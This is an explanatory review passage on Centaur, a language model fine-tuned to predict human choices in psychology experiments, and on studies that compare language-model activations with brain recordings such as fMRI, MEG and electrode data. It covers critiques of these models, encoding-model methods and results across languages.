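In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, to test how much model size matters. For new participants in the same experiments, size hardly mattered. A model with 0.6 billion weights predicted people's behaviour as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur did, provided that the smaller model's adapters reduced each list to 32 numbers rather than eight. The gain from fine-tuning was about ten times the gain from using a larger model.

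Size mattered much more when Oh and Gobet tested the models on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. The eight models they could compare most fairly had scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on Psych-101, but scored between 0.79 and 1.03 on the new experiments. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned. Good predictions for new participants are therefore weak evidence that a model will predict a new experiment. Binz and colleagues found the same pattern when they made a smaller Centaur with 8 billion weights. It did nearly as well as the full version on material close to its training data but generalised less reliably.

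### Response times

People usually take longer to choose when the options are more evenly matched. Hick's law relates their response time to the entropy of the choice:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the options. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, while options with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent have an entropy of 0.33. Binz and colleagues calculated the entropy of Centaur's predictions and compared it with nearly four million response times. A statistical model accounted for 87 percent of the variance in response times when it used Centaur's entropies, 75 percent when it used Llama's, and 77 percent when it used those of the cognitive models.

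These percentages include variance that the statistical model assigns to groups within the data, such as people who are slow throughout, so the differences between the three figures are more informative than the 87 percent. Centaur was not trained to predict response times, so this result is a real prediction of a new measurement. But Da Pelo and colleagues object that any model that predicts choices well should also predict response times, whatever its mechanism.

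### Using Centaur to improve a theory

Centaur can help researchers find what a simpler theory leaves out. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product as good (1) or not (0), and the participants knew that the experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time.

Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, to explain people's choices. One of its explanations was that people count the positive ratings and follow the most accurate expert only if there is a tie. This rule predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters, was 181.7. Lower scores are better, and Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule missed a predictable part of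 people's choices.

Binz and colleagues then inspected the ten choices for which Centaur's advantage over the rule was greatest. People had often chosen the product with fewer positive ratings when a more accurate expert preferred it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a mixture of two scores. One is the number of positive ratings, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the best expert outweighs the other three combined. A parameter σ sets the second score's share of the mixture. The new rule scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and a person can understand it.

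Suppose the experts give product A the ratings 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B the ratings 0, 1, 1, 1. B is ahead 3 to 2 by counting, but A is ahead 1.125 to 0.875 on the other score. If σ is 0.9, the mixture is 1.21 for A and 1.09 for B, so it correctly predicts that people choose A.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two shortcuts, contrary to an older theory that they add up the ratings with a weight for each expert. Their data can't establish this, because the mixture is mathematically the same as a single weighted sum with the weights 1, 1 − σ/2, 1 − 3σ/4 and 1 − 7σ/8. If σ is 0.9, these are 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. Someone who uses two shortcuts would make the same choices as someone who adds up the ratings but trusts the best expert much more than the others. Centaur helped to find a better description of people's choices, but the description fits at least two mechanisms.

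Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur to estimate how much of people's behaviour a theory could still explain. They trust such estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. They do not regard their own models as theories of cognition, since the models specify no mechanism and don't explain how a person arrives at a choice. They also describe work by Rmus and colleagues, who had a language model write cognitive models as computer code. The resulting programs predicted people's behaviour at least as well as Centaur did, and a psychologist can read them line by line.

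### Predicting the next choice and generating a session

The scores in the table all come from predicting one choice at a time. Centaur may give B the highest probability, but if the person presses C, the input for the next prediction contains C. When Centaur simulates a participant, there are no human choices to correct its errors. The researcher samples a choice from its probabilities, adds that choice and its outcome to the text, and has Centaur predict the next one, so an early error can affect the rest of the session.

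Namazova and colleagues use a game called reversal learning to show how misleading next-choice prediction can be. One of two slot machines pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swap without warning. A player who learns from rewards will mostly stay with one machine, then switch to the other soon after the swap. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about this player nearly every time. But if the program plays alone, it will stay with the same machine even after the swap, because it doesn't take rewards into account.

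They tested Centaur on this game with data from a simple learning model, not from people. The model keeps an estimated value V for each machine and updates it after each round:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The reward r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the learning rate α is 0.5. If a machine's value V starts at 0.5, a win raises it to 0.75 and a loss lowers it to 0.25. The model usually chooses the machine with the higher value. For instance, after one win on the first machine, it chooses that machine again about 65 percent of the time.

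Centaur predicted this learning model's choices better than a version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions. But when each played the game alone 32 times, Llama's switching after the swap was closer to the learning model's. Centaur's tendency to switch was weak and varied greatly between runs. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it moved between the two almost at random. The test shows that Centaur can fail to learn from rewards in a game very similar to some in its training data, whereas earlier studies found that people and animals switch within several rounds. Because the comparison data were artificial, the test doesn't measure how far Centaur is from people in this game.

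In each game of the horizon task, the player chooses between two slot machines, making the first four choices as instructed and then either one or six free choices. With six, it can be worth trying the less familiar machine first, because there is time to use what the player learns. People do this more in the longer games. Centaur predicted people's next choice about as well as the learning model did, but when it played alone, the length of the game did not affect its choices the way it affects people's, and its choices did not improve as much over the six rounds.

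Binz and colleagues had run the same task with Centaur playing alone and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur's average reward of 54.1 points was statistically equivalent to people's 52.8, within a margin of 3 points. It also explored the uncertain option about as much as people did. The two findings may be compatible, because a player could earn a normal reward and explore a normal amount overall without exploring more in longer games. But psychologists designed the horizon task to measure that difference, so a model that lacks it does not reproduce the experiment's main result.

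In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. They work out the rule from feedback, and then the rule changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, predicted people's choices less well than a model built for the task. When it generated choices on its own, it made many more errors than people do. It often kept using the old rule after the change and also abandoned rules that were still correct.

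Binz and colleagues have better evidence from the rocket game, in which Centaur's simulated players varied in strategy much as people do. Centaur also resembled people in a study where participants predicted the moves of either human players or an artificial agent in economic games. It correctly predicted 64 percent of the human players' moves but only 35 percent of the agent's, and people had also found the agent harder to predict.

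Russ Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called Centaur the first model to do all these tasks "just like a human subject", according to the *New York Times* article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. That is a fair description of its predictions of people's next choices. But the evidence on sessions that Centaur generates alone is mixed and covers only a handful of tasks.

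### Memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur tasks outside the normal human range. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could recall up to 256, O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, in *Science*. Bowers also told O'Grady that the model could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond on a reaction-time test, far too fast for a person.

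The memory result is especially informative because Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, and Centaur predicted people's responses in them better than a cognitive model did. An attention head can use any earlier token in the input, so a transformer can easily repeat a long list. Centaur evidently learned how people respond to the lists in those experiments without acquiring a memory limit like theirs. If its predictions had been good because its memory was limited, Centaur would have failed on longer lists too.

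In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues also argue that nobody has given Centaur severe tests, so it is unclear whether it shows the effects that matter most to psychological theories. They doubt that psychologists would learn much from Centaur even if it behaved like a person in every test, because predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as a mechanical one but works differently.

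Binz and colleagues defend Centaur by pointing to its breadth. Psychologists once proposed testing general theories in a "cognitive decathlon" of ten experiments, and Centaur has outperformed established models in the equivalent of 16 of these. This answers the criticism that Centaur succeeds only in a few favourable cases. It is a weaker answer to Bowers and colleagues, because a model can fit the data better on average and still miss the effect an experiment was designed to show, as happened in the horizon task.

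Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that researchers can put into words, which includes experiments with lists of 256 digits. A defender could say that nobody should expect Centaur to handle such long lists, but that objection would be reasonable only if Binz and colleagues had limited their claim to experiments like those in Psych-101.

### Does Centaur use the instructions?

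Centaur might predict choices from patterns in earlier choices, such as a tendency to alternate between two keys, without understanding the task as a participant must. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even when its input contained no description of the task. In other tasks, where they removed the earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models.

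Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran three tests on the four tasks in which Centaur had fitted people's behaviour best. In one test, they deleted the instructions and kept the record of each round. In another, they deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a series of key presses. In the last, they replaced the instructions with a command to output J whenever the symbol that precedes a choice appeared, whatever else the text contained.

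Centaur still predicted people significantly better than the cognitive models in two of the four tasks when it had only the key presses. It beat them in all four tasks both when the instructions were missing and when the command to output J replaced them. But in every test it did significantly worse than with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

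The result with key presses alone is good evidence that such cues are enough to beat some cognitive models. The other two results are weaker evidence against Centaur. In one of the tasks, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Even without instructions, an attentive reader could work out the task, because the record of each round includes a description of the tree, the name of the garden and the points the person won or missed.

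The command to output J also conflicts with the rest of the text, which shows a person pressing other keys too. Centaur learned to predict what the person does next, and J would often have been the wrong prediction. A stronger test would put the command at the start of a new session and let Centaur make every choice. A person would then press J each time, and a good simulation should too.

Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The article also quoted Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study. Burr thought that tests on four tasks did not refute the whole approach, especially since Centaur did best with the full text, but that they had shifted the burden of proof to the approach's defenders.

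Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut idea more thoroughly, using their own smaller models and about 30 experiments. They separated the text into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices, and removed these step by step. In the most informative test, they kept the layout of each round but replaced the details with placeholders, so the model still had access to the person's earlier choices but not to what the person had been shown or what reward followed.

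This removed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned, by Oh and Gobet's measure, and left their predictions worse than chance. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the rounds. Shuffling made no difference in a task with independent rounds, but it did in one where each round depended on the person's earlier responses. These models therefore rely heavily on the content of the task.

The findings of Liu and Ding and of Oh and Gobet are compatible because the two teams used different standards. Liu and Ding found that Centaur could sometimes beat cognitive models even with most of its information missing. Oh and Gobet measured how much worse their models became, and found a large decline. A model can use both people's habits and the content of the task. Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur itself, so that larger model may depend more on habits, although it was trained on the same texts.

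### Can a general-purpose model match Centaur?

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur's result in the rocket game with five general-purpose language models that had no training on Psych-101. They gave each model the instructions and a file about the rewards, then compared its answers with 300 human decisions from 150 rounds. They couldn't read the probabilities directly from most of these models, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's.

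Llama 4 Maverick scored best of the five models at 0.54 (lower is better), followed by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 at 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.58. All five did better than the published scores for the original Llama (0.63) and the cognitive model (0.61), and came close to Centaur's 0.51. The difference between Maverick and Centaur was not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a fit like Centaur's is not unique and does not indicate a human-like mechanism.

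But besides describing the game, the file listed where each rocket would go and which aliens would hand over treasure in each round. A person has to discover this by playing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's rewards from the file, Maverick's score rose to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, almost the same as guessing at random. The models' success therefore came largely from information that players don't have.

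The comparison is also statistically rough. Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate how much Centaur's scores varied from one decision to the next, and with only 300 decisions, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good. They had also set their models to give the most probable answer every time, so the variation between the 150 answers came from small irregularities in how the companies' systems run and may have little to do with the probability the model assigns to each option. Da Pelo and colleagues advise caution about the comparison for some of these reasons.

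Other studies support their broader point better. Oh and Gobet's smallest successful model has less than a hundredth as many weights as Centaur but predicts new participants' behaviour equally well, and the programs that Rmus and colleagues obtained do so with a few readable equations. Since such different systems reach similar scores, the score can't show which works most like a person.

### Language models as substitute participants

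Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could try out an experiment on Centaur before running it on people, to find the design that produces the largest effect or to estimate how many participants they need. Namazova and colleagues compare this use with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A substitute participant would likewise be useful even if it didn't work the way human minds do. But it would have to generate realistic sessions in new experiments, because researchers already have human data for old ones. A psychologist who had used Centaur to plan the horizon task might have found no effect of game length and dropped the experiment, even though people do show the effect.

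Most researchers who use language models in place of people use ordinary chatbots rather than Centaur, and chatbots may be worse for the purpose. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, a 2026 paper by Binz and colleagues, reports that the training that turns a base model into an assistant consistently makes its behaviour less human-like. The paper also introduced a larger dataset, Psych-201, with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

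In *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, Zhicheng Lin accepts language models as tools for simulation but rejects them as replacements for human participants. One fallacy is to treat a language model as the average human. Another is to treat an identity as having a fixed essence, which can happen when a researcher tells a model to answer as a member of some group and takes the reply as typical of everyone in it. Lin also objects to using a model's output as evidence about people. A simulation can suggest a hypothesis or expose a badly worded question, but researchers still have to check the result against human data.

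Evidence on variety between individuals bears on the first two objections. A model could predict each choice fairly well and still generate a thousand sessions that are all much alike. Centaur avoids this in some tasks. In the horizon task, the standard deviation of rewards was 2.89 across its simulated players and 2.90 across people. Its runs of the rocket game included the different strategies that people use, not just a blend of them.

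Simulated players can also vary in ways that don't match human variation. Centaur's runs of the reversal game differed greatly, but some simulated players never gave up a losing machine and others seemed to choose at random. A researcher who looked only at the spread of the results could mistake this for normal human diversity. It is more useful to compare which strategies appear in the simulated and human groups, and how common each one is.

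Even where Centaur gets the overall mixture right, it offers little help with particular groups. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 largely lacks information about participants' age, personality and social background, and that most participants come from rich Western countries. They hope to add such details in later versions. For now, a researcher could write in the instructions that the player is 70 years old, but Centaur's fine-tuning included almost no examples showing what difference that makes.

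## How are models compared with brain activity, and what has been found?

Very different systems predict people's choices about equally well, so researchers also compare models with brain recordings, which can reveal intermediate states. A person and a language model process the same text, and researchers test whether the model's activations correspond to the person's brain activity. They call this correspondence representational alignment and usually measure it with an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the language model's activations.

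### Building an encoding model

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Each person heard the whole book in their native language, in nine parts totalling about 99 minutes. Guo and colleagues gave the same text to a language model and took each word's activation at one layer. They reduced each activation to 100 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most.

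fMRI is slow, and this study recorded only one image every two seconds. Guo and colleagues therefore spread each word's numbers over time, following the typical course of the blood response, and took one set of values per image. This gave them a table with about 3,000 rows, one for each image, and 100 columns. They also had the activity of every voxel in each image.

Ridge regression then finds 100 weights that turn each row of the table into a prediction for one voxel. Let y<sub>t</sub> be the voxel's activity in image t, and x<sub>t,1</sub> to x<sub>t,100</sub> the numbers in that row. The weights b₁ to b₁₀₀ are those that make this total as small as possible:

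Σ<sub>t</sub> (y<sub>t</sub> − b₁x<sub>t,1</sub> − … − b₁₀₀x<sub>t,100</sub>)² + λ(b₁² + … + b₁₀₀²)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the recording. The second part penalises large weights, and λ controls how strongly. With one column, the best weight would be Σxy/(Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 20 and Σx² is 10, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 when λ is 10. Smaller weights fit the training data a little worse but are less likely to fit its noise. Researchers try several values of λ on the training data and keep the one that works best.

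A regression with 100 adjustable weights can fit some of the noise in any recording, so researchers have to test it on data not used to fit it. Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on eight parts of the book, predicted the voxel's activity in the ninth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The raw score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

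### The noise ceiling and the brain score

Even a perfect model of how people respond to a story would not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings also contain scanner noise and the effects of head movements and stray thoughts. Researchers therefore estimate the noise ceiling, here the highest correlation a model could reach, and divide the raw correlation by it to get a brain score. If an encoding model reaches 0.30 for a voxel with a ceiling of 0.50, its brain score is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

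In the example, the model captures 36 percent of the explainable variance, not 60 percent, because the share of variance that a prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation. The model accounts for 9 percent of the variance in the recording, and a perfect model would account for 25 percent. Some studies divide correlations and others divide variances, so two published scores may not be comparable.

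Guo and colleagues obtained a raw correlation of 0.213 for English listeners with LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. Dividing this by the ceiling of 0.251 gives a brain score of 0.85. The model accounted for roughly 4.5 percent of the variance in the recorded signal, and a perfect model would have accounted for about 6.3 percent. A model can therefore have a high brain score while accounting for only a small part of a noisy recording.

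The meaning of the score also depends on how researchers estimate the ceiling. Guo and colleagues estimated it by correlating the brain activity of different people who heard the same story, so a response that is reliable in one listener but absent in the others counts as noise. A score near 1 means the model predicts the responses that listeners have in common, which is close to the standard Cao and Yamins propose for models of vision.

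### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers can also compare a model with a brain without fitting any weights. In representational similarity analysis, they measure how similar the model's activations are for each pair of sentences, then do the same for the patterns of brain activity, and compare the two sets of similarities. Suppose the sentences are:

- A: The dog chased the ball.
- B: A puppy ran after a toy.
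- C: The bank raised its rates.

| Pair | Similarity in the model | Similarity in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The invented similarities all differ between the model and the brain, but in both, A and B are the most similar pair and B and C are the least similar. The correlation between the two columns is 0.98. A real study would need far more than three pairs, and one with 100 sentences has 4,950.

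Representational similarity analysis can compare systems with different numbers of units because it uses one similarity score for each pair of sentences in each system. But it usually weights all activations equally, so it may show a poor match when a brain area uses only a few of the distinctions that a language model makes. An encoding model can still predict that area well by giving those distinctions large weights.

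Researchers have also studied the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, in bilingual people. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* reports that the relations among meanings in the hippocampus resembled those inside a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

### The first large comparisons

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 set the pattern for later work. *The neural architecture of language* (2021), by Schrimpf and colleagues, tested how well artificial networks predicted brain responses to sentences, using several datasets and types of recording. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, transformers accounted for a substantial share of the explainable variance. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity and human behaviour better. Schrimpf and colleagues presented the models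 as simplified approximations of some aspects of brain processing. A later reanalysis has raised doubts about how much of this fit requires a language model.

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) found that the middle layers of transformers predict brain activity best. Many studies have since found the same. A plausible reason is that the first layers still represent words largely separately and the last ones are specialised for predicting the next token.

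*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) reported that activations reflecting a word's context predicted brain activity better than lists of numbers that stay the same wherever the word occurs. Listeners' brains also showed signs of predicting the next word before it began, and these predictions agreed with those of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Activity in language areas increased after a surprising word. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) summarises these findings.

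The advantage of context is the most useful of these results for comparing representations, because it means the match depends on more than how common words are and which words have related meanings. The results on prediction show only that people and models both anticipate words.

### Do models and brains process words in the same order?

A transformer processes a word in a fixed sequence of layers. If a brain goes through similar steps, early layers should match brain activity soon after a word begins, and late layers should match it later. A scanner that takes one image every two seconds is too slow to show this difference in timing.

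Goldstein and colleagues therefore used electrode recordings from nine epilepsy patients who had listened to a 30-minute story. They built a separate encoding model for every combination of electrode, GPT-2 XL layer (48 in total) and moment (161 in total, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after). For each layer, they then found the moment at which its predictions were most accurate.

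In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, later layers best predicted later activity. Across 46 electrodes, the correlation between a layer's number and the time at which it best predicted activity was 0.85. It was 0.92 in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole, although these areas had only 13 and 6 electrodes. The best predictions were spread over the longest time in the temporal pole, where the first layer predicted activity best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. The layers showed no clear order in the middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, near the areas that first process sound.

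These figures are for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Goldstein and colleagues report similar results for words it failed to predict and for Llama 2, a more recent model. They acknowledge that a match before a word begins is ambiguous, because the listener may be anticipating the word or still processing the words before it.

The order in which the layers match brain activity depends partly on what the middle layers compute. Goldstein and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that the layers match the brain at different times only because they contain different mixtures of two words. This could happen because a transformer's activations change from representing one word to representing the next as it computes its prediction. They replaced the layers between the first and the last with artificial ones, which were weighted averages of those two. Across 10,000 such replacements,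 the real layers followed the order of brain activity significantly better than the artificial ones.

Goldstein and colleagues also tried features that linguists use to describe the sounds, parts, grammar and meaning of words. These predicted brain activity less well than GPT-2 XL and showed no significant order. But this is weak evidence against linguistic theories in general. With only four kinds of feature, even a fairly clear order could fail to reach significance. Also, the features for meaning came from a program trained to recognise names, which few linguists would accept as a theory of meaning. The researchers note that other ways of encoding the linguistic features might predict brain activity better, possibly even outperforming language models.

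*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same order in healthy people. The study used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces around the head. MEG follows changes within milliseconds but locates them less precisely than electrodes do. The recordings covered ten hours of audiobook, but only three listeners. The study compared these recordings with 17 language models, or 22 in a longer version of the paper.

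Their regression ran in the opposite direction from an encoding model. It predicted a model's activations from the brain recordings:

Ŵ = argmin<sub>W</sub> ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here X contains the MEG signals at one moment relative to the start of each word, Y contains the model's activations for those words, and Ŵ is the best-fitting table of weights. This regression predicts the activations from the brain signals, so its score falls if the model represents something that has no trace in the recording, such as a rare spelling. An encoding model predicts the brain signals from the activations. Its score need not fall, because it can give that information a weight near zero.

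For nine layers of each model, Raugel and colleagues found the time at which the layer best matched brain activity, then correlated that time with the layer's depth. The correlation was 0.99 when they averaged the times over nine models. Among these models, GPT-2 XL had the lowest correlation, at 0.85. Two of the models were recurrent designs rather than standard transformers, which means they carry a summary of earlier text forward from word to word. Their deeper layers also reached their best match later.

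The correlation of 0.99 measures how regularly the best times increase with depth. Unlike a brain score, it does not measure how well the models predict brain activity. Nine layers that matched the brain only weakly would still give a correlation of 1 if their best times increased by one millisecond per layer. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so nine layers provide less evidence than nine independent measurements would.

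The control experiments are more informative than the size of the correlation. Models with random weights did not show the order, so a stack of layers is not enough to produce it. For one version of Llama, the correlation was 0.19 when the model received each word without context and 0.93 when it received 1,000 words. The order was also weaker in very small models. The order appeared for both predictable words (a correlation of 0.92) and surprising words (0.83), so it does not arise only when the listener and the model both expect the word.

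BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, matched the brain's sequence much less closely than the other models did, even though their activations matched brain activity about as well. Both models can use words that come after the current one, which a listener has not yet heard. A model can therefore contain much of the same information as the brain without producing it in the same sequence.

When the order does match, it is better evidence of a shared process than a brain score alone, but the resemblance is still coarse. Any system has to identify a word before it can combine it with its context, so the task may explain part of the order. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether the order comes from training on next-word prediction or from the structure of language.

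Goldstein and colleagues also note that a transformer passes a word through successive layers, each with its own weights, whereas in the recordings a similar sequence unfolded over time within a single brain area. They suggest that such an area may work more like a recurrent network, which reuses the same connections.

### Do the results hold across languages?

Most early comparisons used English text and English speakers. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026), in *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, extended them to 21 languages. They used multilingual models, which are trained on text in many languages and tend to give similar activations to translations of the same sentence. Researchers can therefore fit an encoding model to the brain activity of speakers of some languages and use it, without further fitting, to predict the brain activity of speakers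 of another.

De Varda and colleagues had described the design a year earlier in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*. They first tested 20 language models on existing fMRI recordings of people listening to a short passage in one of 12 languages. The encoding models predicted brain activity above chance when fitted and tested in the same language, and also when fitted on 11 languages and tested on the remaining one, even if it came from a different family. Transfer to a new language worked best with the language models that gave the most similar activations to translations of the same sentence.

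In a harder test, de Varda and colleagues fitted encoding models to other recordings, some from people reading unconnected sentences in English. These models also predicted new recordings from speakers of nine more languages who listened to a passage. Word length and frequency could not explain the transfer, and there was no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did. The researchers conclude that the shared component is probably meaning.

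In *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026), an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fedorenko describes the result as "something fundamentally similar in how the brain communicates". The transfer shows that the relation between activations and brain activity is partly the same for speakers of different languages. But de Varda and colleagues averaged the activity over the language network, so they tested only when the network as a whole responds more or less strongly. Two brains could be alike in this respect and still represent a sentence with different patterns of activity inside the network. Guo and colleagues add that the test with new recordings had only two or three participants per language, and that the passages lasted about four and a half minutes.

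Guo and colleagues' own study covers only three languages but has much more data for each, with 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French listeners. It includes two models with the same architecture and size, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B. About 90 percent of LLaMA's training text was English, while an estimated 55 percent of Baichuan's was Chinese. For comparison, the study also includes XLM-R, a smaller model that learned to fill in missing words in many languages.

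| Model | Brain score, English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA matched English listeners best and Chinese listeners worst, while Baichuan matched Chinese listeners best. This is good evidence that a model's training text affects how well it matches a listener. A person who knows little Chinese would also be a poor guide to how a Chinese speaker's brain responds to a story. Each language was recorded at a different institution, so differences between scanners could affect the scores. But a worse scanner would lower both models' scores for that language, so it could not explain why the better model changes from one language to another.

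The study's conclusions about grammar are less secure. Guo and colleagues measured the distance between two languages as the share of grammatical features on which they differ, which was 21 percent for English and French and 48 percent for English and Chinese. Brain scores fell as distance from a model's main language increased, even after the researchers accounted for the amount of training text. The fall was 2.3 times as steep in the inferior frontal gyrus, which they associate with grammar, as in the back of the temporal lobe, which they associate with word meanings. But three languages provide only three distances, and Guo and colleagues want at least ten languages before drawing a firm conclusion.

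An encoding model fitted to English listeners kept 73 percent of its performance with French listeners and 52 percent with Chinese ones. French resembles English in vocabulary and alphabet as well as grammar, so its advantage over Chinese may have little to do with grammar. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with de Varda and colleagues' finding that similar grammar does not explain transfer.

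A property of a model's software can be mistaken for a property of the brain. In XLM-R, the layer that best matched brain activity was the 15th for English and the 18th for Chinese, which could be taken to mean that Chinese requires more processing. Guo and colleagues estimate that up to about 60 percent of this difference arises because XLM-R splits Chinese words into more tokens (2.4 on average, compared with 1.4 for English words) and has to combine them before it can represent the whole word.

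### How far does the match extend beyond language?

The models in Guo and colleagues' study predicted almost none of the activity in the multiple demand network, where the raw correlations were below 0.04 and not significant. This is unsurprising, because listening to a story without a task hardly engages that network. Other studies have compared models with people making decisions, reasoning or learning games.

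Binz and colleagues tested Centaur with fMRI recordings from the game with two rockets and two planets. They used its activations before each choice and after each reward to predict activity in regions across the brain. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, the highest correlation was about 0.37. Centaur predicted activity better than Llama, but the difference shrank in the later layers. Centaur's training data included versions of this game, so its activations probably carry more information about choices and rewards than Llama's. This would make activity easier to predict in brain regions that respond to choices and rewards, whether or not Centaur chooses as people do.

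In a second comparison, Binz and colleagues used recordings of five people each reading 1,000 six-word sentences, mainly to check that training on human choices had not damaged Llama's existing match with the language network. When they pooled the results from all layers, Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's (95 percent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the difference was not significant in any single layer. These results show no damage, but they are very weak evidence that learning from human choices made the model more like a brain.

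Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that general-purpose models can match brain activity in the rocket game without special training. They gave three models an example of typical activity in 14 brain regions, then had each model write down 14 values at every decision. The average correlation with people's recorded brain activity was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

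These correlations are much higher than Centaur's, but they measure how well a model predicts the differences between regions at each decision. Suppose one region is usually very active in this game, another moderately active and a third hardly active. A program that output 3, 2 and 1 at every decision would get a high correlation each time, although it could not distinguish one decision from another. Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur could predict when activity within a region rises and falls, which is much harder.

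Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not comparable, that their experiment does not replicate Centaur's, and that the models may have partly reproduced the example. Their result is a good reason to check what a correlation was calculated over, but it does not show that Centaur's result is easy to obtain.

Deductive reasoning provides a more direct test, since the extra processing for hard syllogisms happens in brain areas outside the language network. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) compared language models with fMRI recordings from people solving deductive problems. The models accounted for a substantial fraction of the explainable variance in reasoning-related areas across all the problems, but for less of it within a single type of problem.

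The difference matters because the overall figure can come from telling the types apart. For example, problems with "if" might produce more brain activity than problems with "all" and "some". A model whose activations separate these two types could predict that difference without any information about why one "if" problem takes more work than another. The match is weaker within each type, and those results are the better guide to whether models and people go through similar steps.

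Xiao and colleagues also used the recordings to shift the models' activations in directions derived from both the model and the brain, which raised accuracy on reasoning problems by up to 13 percentage points. The recordings evidently contained information that the models could use. This suggests that the models were missing something, and it does not show that they already reasoned as people do.

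*Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us* (Lynn, 2026) describes a study by Botos Csaba, Sreejan Kumar, Momchil Tomov and colleagues in which 32 people learned simple video games in an fMRI scanner, working out the rules as they played. Language models that reason in text before they act, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and models from the Qwen3.5 family, played the same games from written descriptions of the screen. The best of them took about as many moves as people to win for the first time.

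The language models' activations predicted brain activity with a correlation of about 0.06, several times higher than for game-playing programs that learn from rewards, which scored below 0.01. But a correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in the recordings, and is well below the noise ceiling. The match was strongest in the visual areas at the back of the brain, where a description of what is on the screen could help to predict activity even if it contained no information about how people work out the rules.

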